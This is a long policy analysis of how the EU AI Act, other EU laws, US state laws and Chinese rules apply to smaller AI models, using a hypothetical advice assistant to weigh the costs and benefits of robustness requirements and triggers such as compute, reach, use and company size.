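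A system is high-risk if it matches a use on the Act's list or serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Examples of listed uses in the European Commission's *AI Act* include marking exams, sorting job applications and deciding who can get a loan. To qualify through the list, a system has to match a specific use, not just operate in the same field.

The list probably doesn't cover the advice assistant. It covers systems that help public authorities decide whether someone is eligible for a benefit, but the assistant is a private app that tells people whether to give up a benefit. Even if both used the same model and gave the same wrong answer, only the authority's system would have to meet Article 15.

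The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation gives missing standards and late preparation by national governments as the reasons.

Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, though public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption could encourage companies to switch models before the deadline. A lender that moved its credit scoring to a smaller model in November 2027 could keep using it without meeting Article 15, while one that switched in January 2028 would probably have to comply.

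The missing standards are a particular problem for robustness, because Article 15 doesn't give a maximum failure rate. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one relevant standard in October 2026, on how providers manage quality, and were still developing the others. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the rules the standard covers. Without a robustness standard, a provider has to decide what level of robustness is appropriate and be ready to defend that choice.

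Some rules apply whether or not a system is high-risk. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell people they are dealing with AI. Since 2 December, the Act has also banned systems that create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose and systems that foreseeably produce such images because they lack adequate safeguards.

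The ban is a useful precedent for robustness rules. Providers must take foreseeable misuse into account and correct misuse that comes to light. This duty applies regardless of how much compute was used to train the model, so it would cover a small image model like the one in DeepNude. The regulation limits the duty to misuse that doesn't require significant technical changes, so it may not cover a model whose safeguards someone has removed by fine-tuning.

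### Who enforces the rules

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Office can demand information, get access to a model for testing, order a provider to reduce risks, have a model withdrawn from the market, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers if discussions fail.

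*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

The EU's AI Office may pay less attention to smaller models. Limited resources and recent incidents could push it to concentrate on the most extreme risks, according to *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, told Bertuzzi that enforcement should also cover fundamental rights and wider harm to society.

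The AI Office supervises an AI system if the same company or corporate group provides both the system and the general-purpose model in it, with some exceptions. National authorities supervise most other systems, including an advice app that runs on another company's model. Governments had to name a national contact point by August 2025, but the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) found that the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 member states in March 2026.

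### Other EU laws

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, does use reach to decide which rules apply. A platform or search engine with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce systemic risks, including harm to fundamental rights, elections and public health. Hacker and colleagues prefer this approach because the law isn't limited to the most advanced platforms, so an old one stays covered as long as enough people use it.

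A smaller model can come under these duties as part of a large platform. If a social network with 50 million EU users built a small model into its feed, the network's risk assessment should cover what the model does there. The AI Act partly relies on that assessment, so a weak one could leave the model's own risks unexamined.

A stand-alone assistant is harder to classify. A chatbot service isn't normally an online platform if its conversations are private, because nothing is shared with the public. But an assistant that searches the web might count as a search engine. The advice assistant has 10 million users, so it would be well below the 45 million threshold in either case.

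The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices, with most duties starting in December 2027. It could cover an on-device model as part of a phone or an app. A high-risk system that meets the law's security requirements can also count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. The law addresses attacks and vulnerabilities, so it does little about a model that gives wrong answers to ordinary questions.

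Product liability law can compensate people after a failure. The EU's new product liability directive, (EU) 2024/2853, explicitly treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss. Someone injured by a wrong medicine dose might have a claim if the app was defective, while a person who missed a benefit deadline would have to rely on other law, such as contract or consumer protection rules.

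### Whom the American state laws leave out

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. That is ten times the EU threshold and about 139 times the compute used to train the 8-billion-parameter model. The law's main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework for their frontier models.

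The law therefore excludes a small company's models based on both compute and revenue. It also largely excludes a covered company's smaller models. For example, OpenAI's framework would not have to include a low-cost model trained below the compute threshold, however many people used it.

SB 53 has no specific rule for distillation. It counts the compute used for the original training run and for later changes to the model. A quantised frontier model should therefore remain covered, while a student trained from scratch on a teacher's outputs would probably be judged on its own training compute. The EU rules would treat both models much as SB 53 does.

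The range of harms is also narrow. SB 53 focuses on catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through causes such as weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Late fees of $20 million a month would not qualify, even though they would total more than $1 billion in just over four years.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 expressly covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the new model cost more than $5 million. New York later brought the law closer to California's, so a developer should check the amended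 definition before relying on that clause. Even if the clause remains, many small models would fall below its threshold because they would cost much less than $5 million to distil.

Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It will be the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits apply to large frontier developers, so a company that makes only smaller models would not need one.

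### China regulates services offered to the public

China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply when a company offers a service to the public in mainland China, whatever the size of the model. Providers must take steps to make answers more accurate and reliable. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The measures don't cover companies that use a model only internally.

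The Chinese rules show that a government can regulate AI services offered to the public without a compute threshold. They are a poor guide to what to test, though, because political censorship is one of their central purposes. A model could pass by refusing forbidden topics and still give bad advice about a pension.

### What applies to the advice assistant

Suppose all 10 million users are in the EU, and the company is private and buys its models from other firms. The frontier model exceeds both the EU and California thresholds, and the smaller model has 8 billion parameters.

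| Rule | With the frontier model | With the smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and training summary (Article 53) | Applies to the model's provider | Applies to the model's provider, with exemptions for open licences |
| Hostile testing, risk assessment and incident reports (Article 55) | Applies to the model's provider | Doesn't apply unless the Commission designates the model |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Probably doesn't apply | Probably doesn't apply |
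| Telling users that they are talking to AI | Applies | Applies |
| Risk assessment under the Digital Services Act | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| California's safety framework | Applies to a developer with enough revenue | Doesn't apply |

Switching models therefore removes the duties under Article 55 and California's law. Users lose less protection than this suggests, because those duties mostly concern other dangers. The EU's code of practice, which most leading Western developers have signed, names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also consider other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that discrimination and false statements will get much attention in practice. A late fee wouldn't count as a serious incident that providers must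 report, because those involve harm such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights.

With either model, none of these rules requires anyone to measure how often the assistant answers ordinary questions wrongly, check whether a cheaper replacement fails more often, or find out how many other services would fail along with the assistant. Extending Article 55 to every widely used smaller model would require adversarial testing and incident reports, but these could still miss most of the 2 million extra failures a month.

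## Deciding whether a requirement is justified

A robustness requirement is justified if the harm it prevents outweighs the cost of meeting it. For the advice assistant, the earlier estimates cover everything in this comparison except the average harm per failure, so the easiest approach is to calculate how large that harm would have to be to justify the requirement.

Switching to the smaller model saves $3.6 million a month in running costs and about $14,400 worth of carbon, or $3.61 million in total. It also causes 2 million extra failures, so the saving is about $1.81 per extra failure. Society gains from the switch only if these failures do less than $1.81 of harm on average, counting the ones nobody acts on.

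The company could also keep the smaller model and make it more robust. Suppose a programme of testing and fixes costs $500,000 a month and prevents half of the extra failures. It prevents 1 million failures at $0.50 each, so the programme is worth its cost if the average failure does more than $0.50 of harm. With the programme, the smaller model still saves $3.11 million and causes 1 million extra failures. The frontier model is then the better choice only if the average failure does more than $3.11 of harm.

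The table applies this to the questions used earlier and shows society's monthly gain or loss compared with keeping the frontier model. It again assumes that people act on half of the failures.

| If every request were like this | Average harm per failure | Smaller model alone | Smaller model with programme | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which pack of batteries is cheaper? | $0.10 | +$3.4 million | +$3.0 million | Smaller model alone |
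| When is this bill due? | $10 | −$16.4 million | −$6.9 million | Frontier model |
| Should I give up this benefit? | $500 | −$996 million | −$497 million | Frontier model |
| One benefit question in 300, the rest about batteries | $1.77 | +$0.1 million | +$1.3 million | Smaller model with programme |

For the mixture in the last row, sending only the benefit questions to the frontier model would be better still. This would cost about $12,000 a month and leave a gain of $3.4 million if software could recognise all of those questions, or about $3.1 million if it missed one in ten. The general programme would be the better choice only if the software missed more than 60 per cent of them. A requirement aimed at high-stakes questions can therefore do more good than a general one, at a small fraction of the cost.

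The number of extra failures is uncertain too. The test of 2,300 prompts per model put the gap between the models' failure rates at 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points. The break-even harm is about $6.02 per failure for the smallest gap in that range and $1.06 for the largest. This uncertainty could change the decision for the mixture, but not for a service that answers only questions about bills or benefits.

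### Why the company may choose differently

The company keeps the $3.6 million, while its users pay the late fees. If many users miss the same deadline, people who have never used the app may also wait longer for their benefits. Economists use the term "externalities" for costs that fall on other people.

If every request were about a bill, the switch would cause $20 million of harm a month. The company would still profit from the switch if it bore less than 18 per cent of that harm. It would pay for the robustness programme voluntarily only if it bore at least 5 per cent.

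Liability, the duty to compensate people for harm, can make a company bear more of these costs. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better:

- **Knowledge.** The company knows its users and costs better than a regulator does, which favours liability. But it may not know its failure rate unless someone makes it run a test.
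- **Ability to pay.** A small firm could not compensate 200,000 people who had all missed the same deadline.
- **Chance of a lawsuit.** Hardly anyone would sue over a $20 late fee, and many people would never trace it to the assistant.
- **Administrative cost.** Courts get involved only after harm occurs, whereas a regulator also has to check companies that do none. This favours liability for low-stakes uses.

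*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) shows that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone. Regulators know too little about each risk, and companies that expect to escape lawsuits take too little care.

Even weak liability can lead a company to take a cheap precaution. Suppose the company compensated people for 1 per cent of the harm from wrong answers about benefits. In the mixture, spending $12,000 to send those questions to the frontier model would save it about $33,000 a month in compensation. But liability of 1 per cent would be far too low to justify the $500,000 programme.

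The EU's new product liability rules help with some harms. Companies can't exclude or limit this liability by contract, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) also lets an injured person claim against a company that built its product on free open-source software, even if the software's developer isn't liable.

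But the directive has large gaps in how it covers advice. It excludes purely financial loss. It also excludes discrimination by itself, so it wouldn't help a woman whose care summary understated her needs. It treats AI software as a product but doesn't treat information as one, so courts may have to decide whether a wrong answer counts as software or information. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in June that only about a third of member states had published draft laws to implement the directive.

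Contracts work best between businesses. The advice company could demand a maximum failure rate from the model's provider, but its 10 million users accept standard terms. Concern for reputation works when people notice a failure and know who caused it, as when Apple turned off its news summaries after public complaints. That concern would do little to prevent one extra failure per user every five months. Regulation is therefore most useful where losses are small and scattered, hard to trace, or too large for the company to pay.

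### What the smaller model replaces

The calculation so far assumes that the smaller model replaces a frontier model. Whether a failure rate is acceptable can depend on what people would otherwise have used.

**The model replaces nothing.** If the assistant is a new service, all 4 million of its monthly failures count, but so do its 196 million acceptable answers. If each acceptable answer is worth 10 cents to the user, the service does more good than harm as long as the average failure costs less than about $4.90. The 10 cents should include only the improvement over what people would have done otherwise, such as searching the web or asking a relative. In the medical trial described earlier, people who used a model did no better than people who used other sources, so for some questions the improvement may be close to zero.

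**The model replaces a person.** Suppose a human adviser takes six minutes per question, costs $40 an hour, and gives bad advice 1 per cent of the time. The smaller model then saves nearly $4 a question, and the break-even rises to about $400 per failure. That would justify using the model for bills but still not for benefits. This baseline applies only to questions people would take to an adviser, and few would pay $4 for help comparing batteries. Different advisers also tend to make different mistakes, so they are less likely to all fail in the same way.

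A company could easily choose whichever baseline makes its model look best. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, has its inspectors compare each option with the present situation. If there isn't one, as with a new installation, they start from an option already known to be practicable, such as existing good practice. For the advice assistant, the present situation is the frontier model, so $1.81 is the right break-even.

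### What a rule might cause

Some of the ways companies and users respond to a rule could reduce its benefits. No good measurements of these effects exist for smaller models, but simple calculations can show when they would matter.

If the duties on smaller models cost the advice company more than $3.6 million a month, it would go back to the frontier model. That would be a good result for bills but would waste money on batteries. A firm with 10,000 requests a month would save only $180 a month by sending them all to the smaller model, so a single $6,000 robustness test would use up about 33 months of savings. The firm might return to a frontier model or shut down.

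a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime* argues that audits and impact assessments put startups at a disadvantage because larger rivals can afford them more easily. The venture capital firm a16z (Andreessen Horowitz) invests in startups, but the argument is sound when a duty costs the same for every company. If small firms leave, their customers may also end up depending on fewer models, which makes shared failures more likely.

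Users might also move to services that ignore the rule. a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup* points out that people can easily obtain models from other countries. Suppose the programme cuts the assistant's failure rate from 2 to 1.5 per cent, but some users leave for an unregulated app that fails 4 per cent of the time. If more than one user in five left, total failures would be higher than before the rule. That many users are unlikely to leave if the programme only makes answers better, but more likely to leave if it makes the assistant refuse many harmless questions.

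### Duties triggered by reach

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for taking reach into account. The study, written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, focuses on bias. A chatbot with a slight political slant may hardly affect any one person, but if millions of people use it, it could shift public opinion even if the model isn't especially capable.

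They accept that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But they argue that the risks it creates are "almost certainly materialising right now", whereas experts disagree about how likely the worst frontier risks are. They also think most of the EU's duties for models with systemic risk could cover these harms. For example, a provider could add bias tests to its existing risk report.

Röttger and colleagues also list the main objections to a reach criterion. It would bring more providers under the law, draw attention away from frontier dangers, and make the law more contentious in places where people see bias as a political issue. Regulators would also need a wider range of expertise. Röttger and colleagues leave it to others to weigh these objections.

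Another problem is that reach doesn't measure what is at stake. An assistant that only compares battery prices would face the same duties as one that advises the same number of people on benefits. Röttger and colleagues deliberately exclude the setting of use from their definition and propose reach as one criterion among several. Used that way, reach is a good reason to examine a model more closely, but not to impose expensive duties automatically.

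### Duties only at the frontier

Industry and governments mostly agree that the most advanced systems should form a separate legal category, according to LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) set out an early version of this position. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for enforceable US federal rules for frontier developers.

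Frontier models pose the most severe dangers, and their developers can afford to deal with them. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that a high compute threshold automatically exempts smaller developers. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, call the well-resourced original developers a sensible place to start. Thousands of companies modify those developers' models, and many lack the money and information to assess the risks. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends cost and compute thresholds as perhaps "the only tenable proxy available" until governments can evaluate models well themselves.

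Critics reply that training compute is becoming a worse guide to risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker's view that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Developers can improve a model by giving it more computing time for each answer, which does not increase its training compute. Williams and colleagues cite research in which most of the improvements made after training raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

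A fixed threshold also stops singling out frontier models as more models pass it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects a median of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Lowering the threshold would cover some smaller models, but *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a threshold below the frontier could create unnecessary burdens. Even the 10^24 FLOP threshold it considers would miss the 8-billion-parameter model in the advice example.

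The case for special duties at the frontier is strong where the danger depends on exceptional capabilities. It does little to show that less capable models need no duties, because a model doesn't need exceptional capabilities to give ordinary wrong advice. *Frontier AI Regulation* accepts that if millions of people could build dangerous models, it might be better to put more effort into regulating their use.

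### Duties tied to the use

Writing for a16z, Perault (2025) argues in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that the law should punish harmful uses of AI and not regulate the technology itself. The law punishes someone who attacks a person with a hammer, but it doesn't regulate how companies make hammers. Because fraud and discrimination are already illegal with or without AI, Perault wants governments to spend more on enforcing those laws. Koonin (2026), of Stanford's Hoover Institution, a policy research centre, thinks regulating applications within a country is broadly feasible, but regulating frontier development around the world is much harder.

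Focusing on use has a clear advantage for smaller models because the stakes depend mainly on how they are used. Benefit questions make up only one in 300 requests in the mixture but cause about 94 per cent of the extra harm.

The hammer analogy works for deliberate misuse but not for accidents. Wrong advice is more like a hammer whose head flies off during normal use. The user has done nothing wrong, and the manufacturer is usually in the best position to fix the fault.

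Rules on use can also become very broad. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe a Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI that affected access to jobs and services. By their reading, a company that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm helps decide who sees the advert. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the EU already demands too much of high-risk systems and that this year's changes mostly delayed the problem.

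A weak rule that applies only to the company using a model can make the product less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) proves this with a simple game. A developer makes a general-purpose model safer up to some level, a specialist company improves it further for a particular use, and the two share the revenue, which rises with safety. In the paper's example, the final safety level is 0.50 without any rule but falls to 0.49 when the specialist alone must meet a minimum of 0.49.

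The rule backfires because the specialist must now meet the minimum to sell anything, so the developer can leave more of the safety work to the specialist. The developer's share of the revenue rises from 50 to 88 per cent, which leaves the specialist with too little to gain from doing more than the minimum. The fall in safety is tiny, and the example shows only that such a rule can backfire, but that is still a good reason to give the developer some duties as well.

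### Duties tied to the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large AI developers as companies, the way governments often regulate banks and insurers. Their sample law covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. Companies change more slowly than models, so lawmakers would need to update such a rule less often than one based on models. Lawfare reported that in 2026 the US government was considering a related idea, an industry body whose rules would bind every frontier developer.

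This approach could cover a large developer's smaller models without counting their training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI's o1-mini probably fell below the usual compute thresholds, although it beat many frontier models of its time at mathematics and coding. They suggest that a covered company could be required to publish an up-to-date description of how each of its public models should behave. The company couldn't avoid this by calling a model small or by arguing that an update wasn't a new release.

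A company might try to split its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that the split would be obvious. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" to the objection that dangerous abilities could spread to models well behind the frontier. Their proposal also targets frontier risks, so lawmakers would have to add duties to cover everyday failures.

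The next table applies each approach to three illustrative services that use smaller models.

| What triggers the duty | Advice assistant, model from a large AI company | Advice assistant, model from a small developer | Medicine-dose app with 5,000 users, model from a small developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Frontier model | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
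| High-stakes use | Covered for benefit questions | Covered for benefit questions | Covered |
| Large AI company | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

High-stakes use is the best single trigger for requirements on these services. The number of users should then affect how much a company has to do, because the same precaution prevents more harm when more people use the service. Company size is more useful for deciding who should test a model that many services share, since a large developer can test it once for all of them.

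### How much safety is proportionate?

HSE judges precautions by whether they reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. The Court of Appeal held that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

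This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. As the paper *ALARP* explains, an ordinary analysis supports a safety measure only if the benefits at least equal the costs, whereas ALARP can require one that costs substantially more than the benefits. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* expresses the test as a ratio:

a precaution can be left out if costs ÷ benefits > disproportion factor

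HSE has no formula for the factor, but some of its inspectors use rules of thumb from a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. These set the factor at 2 for low risks to the public, 3 for risks to workers and 10 for high risks to the public. Applying them to the advice assistant would make each precaution necessary at a lower level of harm.

| Disproportion factor | Programme needed if the average failure does more harm than | Frontier model needed if the average failure does more harm than |
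|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary cost-benefit analysis) | $0.50 | $3.11 |
| 2 | $0.25 | $1.56 |
| 3 | $0.17 | $1.04 |
| 10 | $0.05 | $0.31 |

Regulators designed these factors for risks of death and injury. A high factor would be reasonable for an app that recommends medicine doses, but it is hard to see why society should spend $10 to prevent $1 of late fees. HSE also says a cost-benefit analysis can't be the only argument for leaving out a precaution, and can't be used to undermine existing good practice.

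HSE ignores a company's ability to pay, which sounds harsh on small firms. But the test still takes account of their size, because a precaution with a fixed cost prevents less harm when fewer people use the service. If the programme cuts the failure rate by half a percentage point, the number of requests at which it pays is:

monthly requests needed = monthly cost of programme ÷ (0.005 × average harm per failure)

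If a requirement costs $500,000 a month, a service that only compares batteries would need 1 billion requests a month to justify it. A service that answers questions about bills would need 10 million, and one that advises on benefits would need 200,000, so no single reach threshold could suit all three.

ALARP limits which safety measures a company may skip. The EU principle of proportionality applies to lawmakers, whose measures must be able to achieve their aim, go no further than necessary, and not impose an excessive burden. Requiring every advice service to run the full programme would probably go too far if sending high-stakes questions to a better model prevented more harm for $12,000.

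Less costly requirements need less evidence to justify them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* makes a similar distinction between registering a model, which has little downside, and restricting its use, which needs a careful cost-benefit analysis. Suppose the advice company had to publish its failure rates at a cost of $10,000 a month. If publication led it to prevent just 1 per cent of the extra failures, the requirement would break even at $0.50 of harm per failure, the same as the full programme.

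### When nobody knows the probability

A rare shared failure is harder to include because there may be no record from which to estimate its probability. After 24 months without such a failure, the true chance could still be as high as about 12 per cent a month, by the same reasoning as for a model that passes every test. If the same wrong deadline would cost 200,000 people $1,000 each, or $200 million in total, the expected harm could be anywhere from almost nothing to about $24 million a month.

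It is more useful to calculate how likely the failure must be for a precaution to be worth its cost. A safeguard that cost $100,000 a month and halved the damage would be worth it if the chance of failure were above 0.1 per cent a month, or about once in 83 years. A regulator can judge whether that is plausible without a precise estimate. HSE recommends this kind of sensitivity analysis, in which analysts vary the uncertain numbers to see whether the decision changes.

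HSE also gives extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, because society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten that kill one each. A similar argument supports giving extra weight to a shared failure of advice if it would overwhelm the offices that have to correct it. But a regulator should avoid counting that damage twice, once in the $200 million and again in a higher disproportion factor.

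*Dark Speculation* (2025) suggests another way to deal with missing data, in which experts write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be. It argues that underwriters could improve with practice, but it would be hard to know whether they had without real events to check their estimates against. The accounts may be more useful for finding weaknesses, such as a backup that depends on the same model, than for estimating probabilities.

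Some lawyers and economists would set cost-benefit analysis aside when a catastrophe is possible. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein instead recommends the least costly way of achieving the regulator's aim in such cases. A wrong deadline for benefits isn't a catastrophe on that scale, so it doesn't justify precautions at any price. But it still makes sense to look for the cheapest effective precaution when the probability of harm is unknown. For example, releasing an update to 1 per cent of users first would limit the damage from a faulty one if the company checked the results before sending it to everyone else.

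## Writing a requirement and checking that it is met

A requirement has to specify whom it covers (the trigger) and what they must do (the duties). High-stakes use is the best single trigger for services like the advice assistant, but a regulator has to be able to check whether a service meets it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the request of the state's governor, warns that a rule can fail if companies alone decide whether it applies to them.

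### Comparing the triggers

The California experts suggest asking when a quantity becomes known, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. The table compares five possible triggers on those questions.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | When it becomes known | Cost of measuring and checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Models that took the most computation to train | Small models with many users | Before training | Cheap to estimate, but outsiders mostly rely on the developer's figure |
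| Capability | Strong models, however cheaply trained | Weaker models with many users | After training | Moderate, and outsiders can repeat the tests |
| Reach | Popular models of any size | Risky services with few users | After release | Cheap for whoever runs the service, very hard for anyone else |
| Use | Services where mistakes are costly | Harm from uses that look harmless | Before launch | Cheap to declare, but inspectors have to look at real requests |
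| Company size | Large developers and all their models | Small companies with popular models | At any time | Cheap, since accounts already record revenue and spending |

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is currently the best way to pick out general-purpose models that deserve scrutiny, partly because developers know it early and outsiders can verify it. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose that developers notify the regulator when they commit resources to pretraining, which would leave time to plan safety work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that, in practice, the EU, the US and the UK all rely on the figures companies report, which nobody verifies independently.

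Training compute is also a poor measure of what happens after training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that none of the existing thresholds attaches a duty to running a model. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or tries many answers. The California experts conclude that compute works best as a cheap first filter. It is the wrong filter for requirements on smaller models because it removes those models first, and a threshold low enough to keep them would also catch a lot of ordinary research and business.

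A capability trigger would work better for distilled models, because their training compute understates what they can do. In another study from the same collection, Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) combine several benchmark scores into a weighted score and compare it with that of a reference model the regulator chooses. They propose updating the method every six months and guarding against developers who deliberately make their models score low. But a model that scores well below the reference can still give millions of people wrong advice.

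The usual measures of company size fit AI badly. The California experts point out that DeepSeek was a small company when it built a very influential model, and that OpenAI and Anthropic can look small by headcount. A threshold based on headcount would also catch large companies in other industries that are only trying out AI. Spending on AI research, which Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer, avoids most of these problems.

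### Counting the people a model reaches

Röttger and colleagues give the most detailed plan for measuring reach in their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They count only direct interactions, in which a person sends the model something and it responds, such as typing a question into a chatbot or uploading a document for analysis. They exclude reading an article that a model wrote, because counting it would mean that the major models reach almost every internet user.

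The plan has four steps:

1. Every organisation that makes general-purpose models available counts how many people used any of them that month. Those below a reporting threshold, probably in the thousands of users, do nothing more.
2. The rest report monthly figures for each model. They count registered users of their apps and websites, internet addresses for visitors who don't register, and users of their API (application programming interface), the channel through which other companies' software sends requests to a model.
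3. The regulator adds up each model's users across all the organisations that offer it.
4. The regulator compares the total with a second threshold, probably in the millions, above which reach would count towards classifying the model as a systemic risk.

People count only if they send more than a set number of requests in the month. Röttger and colleagues would set that number above one, to leave out people who try a model once, but low enough to include casual users.

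Counting both apps and APIs matters because one API user may be a company with millions of customers. In the advice example, the firm that hosts the smaller model sees a single API user, the advice company, which would report the 10 million users of its app. Under Annex XIII of the AI Act, the advice company counts as one business user. The new method counts some people twice, but Röttger and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible.

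They reject public data such as downloads, online mentions and search volume. These measure popularity, but they can't show how many people used a model in a given month or how many of those people live in the EU, and some are easy to inflate. Surveys don't work either, because people rarely know which version of a model they are using, and the regulator would have to survey a large sample every month.

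These objections are convincing, but accepting them would leave the regulator dependent on reports from the companies it regulates. It would need the power to inspect usage logs. Röttger and colleagues don't address whether the AI Act allows even the monthly reports, and they don't know how many organisations would have to report, though they guess hundreds. They suggest collecting figures for several months before fixing either threshold.

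The method leaves out people who run a model privately for themselves, people who only see its output, and models in critical settings such as hospitals. The last two omissions are serious. A model that summarises care records for a council might have 200 users, all social workers, and affect the care of thousands of people who never use it. According to the study, reach alone doesn't plausibly cause catastrophes, so passing the threshold would be a poor reason to make a provider test for help with biological weapons.

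China already requires providers of AI companions to carry out a safety assessment before launch, and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. The advice assistant would far exceed both thresholds.

A company that replaces the model in an existing product knows the new model's reach before releasing it. The advice company knows on the day it switches models that the new one will serve 10 million people, so a rule can require a test before the switch. The usual objection to basing a requirement on reach, that nobody knows it until after release, applies only to new products.

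### Matching duties to harms

Each duty should address a particular way in which a smaller model does harm.

| Harm | Duty that addresses it |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers too scattered for anyone to notice | Test the version people use and publish its failure rate |
| A fault that spreads to many people at once | Monitor the service and report incidents |
| An update that makes answers worse | Retest, warn deployers and keep the old version ready |
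| A fault with no quick repair | Withdraw the model and switch to a fallback |

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts to rate 27 safety measures. The experts rated incident reporting highest, with 70 to 91 per cent agreeing it would be effective, depending on the type of risk. For independent audits before release, 62 to 87 per cent agreed. These are opinions about large providers, and the survey assumed that companies would carry out each measure well under a competent regulator, so the ratings are probably optimistic for small firms.

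Incident reports are also a poor way to find scattered errors. If the assistant's failure rate rose from 1 to 2 per cent, no single wrong answer would look like an incident. Reports work better when the same error reaches thousands of people, such as a wrong benefit deadline. The California experts recommend making reports compulsory for developers and voluntary for users, and starting with a narrow definition of an incident so that minor complaints don't bury important reports. Even compulsory schemes can miss a lot, as reporting of bad reactions to vaccines has shown, so some schemes protect people who report their own mistakes.

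A fallback that is expensive to run can still cost little to keep ready. If the company had to withdraw the smaller model for a day, answering every request with the frontier model would cost about $133,000 instead of $13,000. Using the frontier model only for benefit questions and pausing the rest of the service would cost less than $500. The fallback also needs its own test, because it may have the same weaknesses as the main model.

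Updates need particular care. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article based on research by the Future Society, a civil-society group, examined 143 changelogs from five large developers. It found that 61.1 per cent of updates could increase systemic risk and only 4.8 per cent focused on safety. The first figure covers any update that added features, improved abilities or brought a model to more people, so it doesn't show that most updates did harm.

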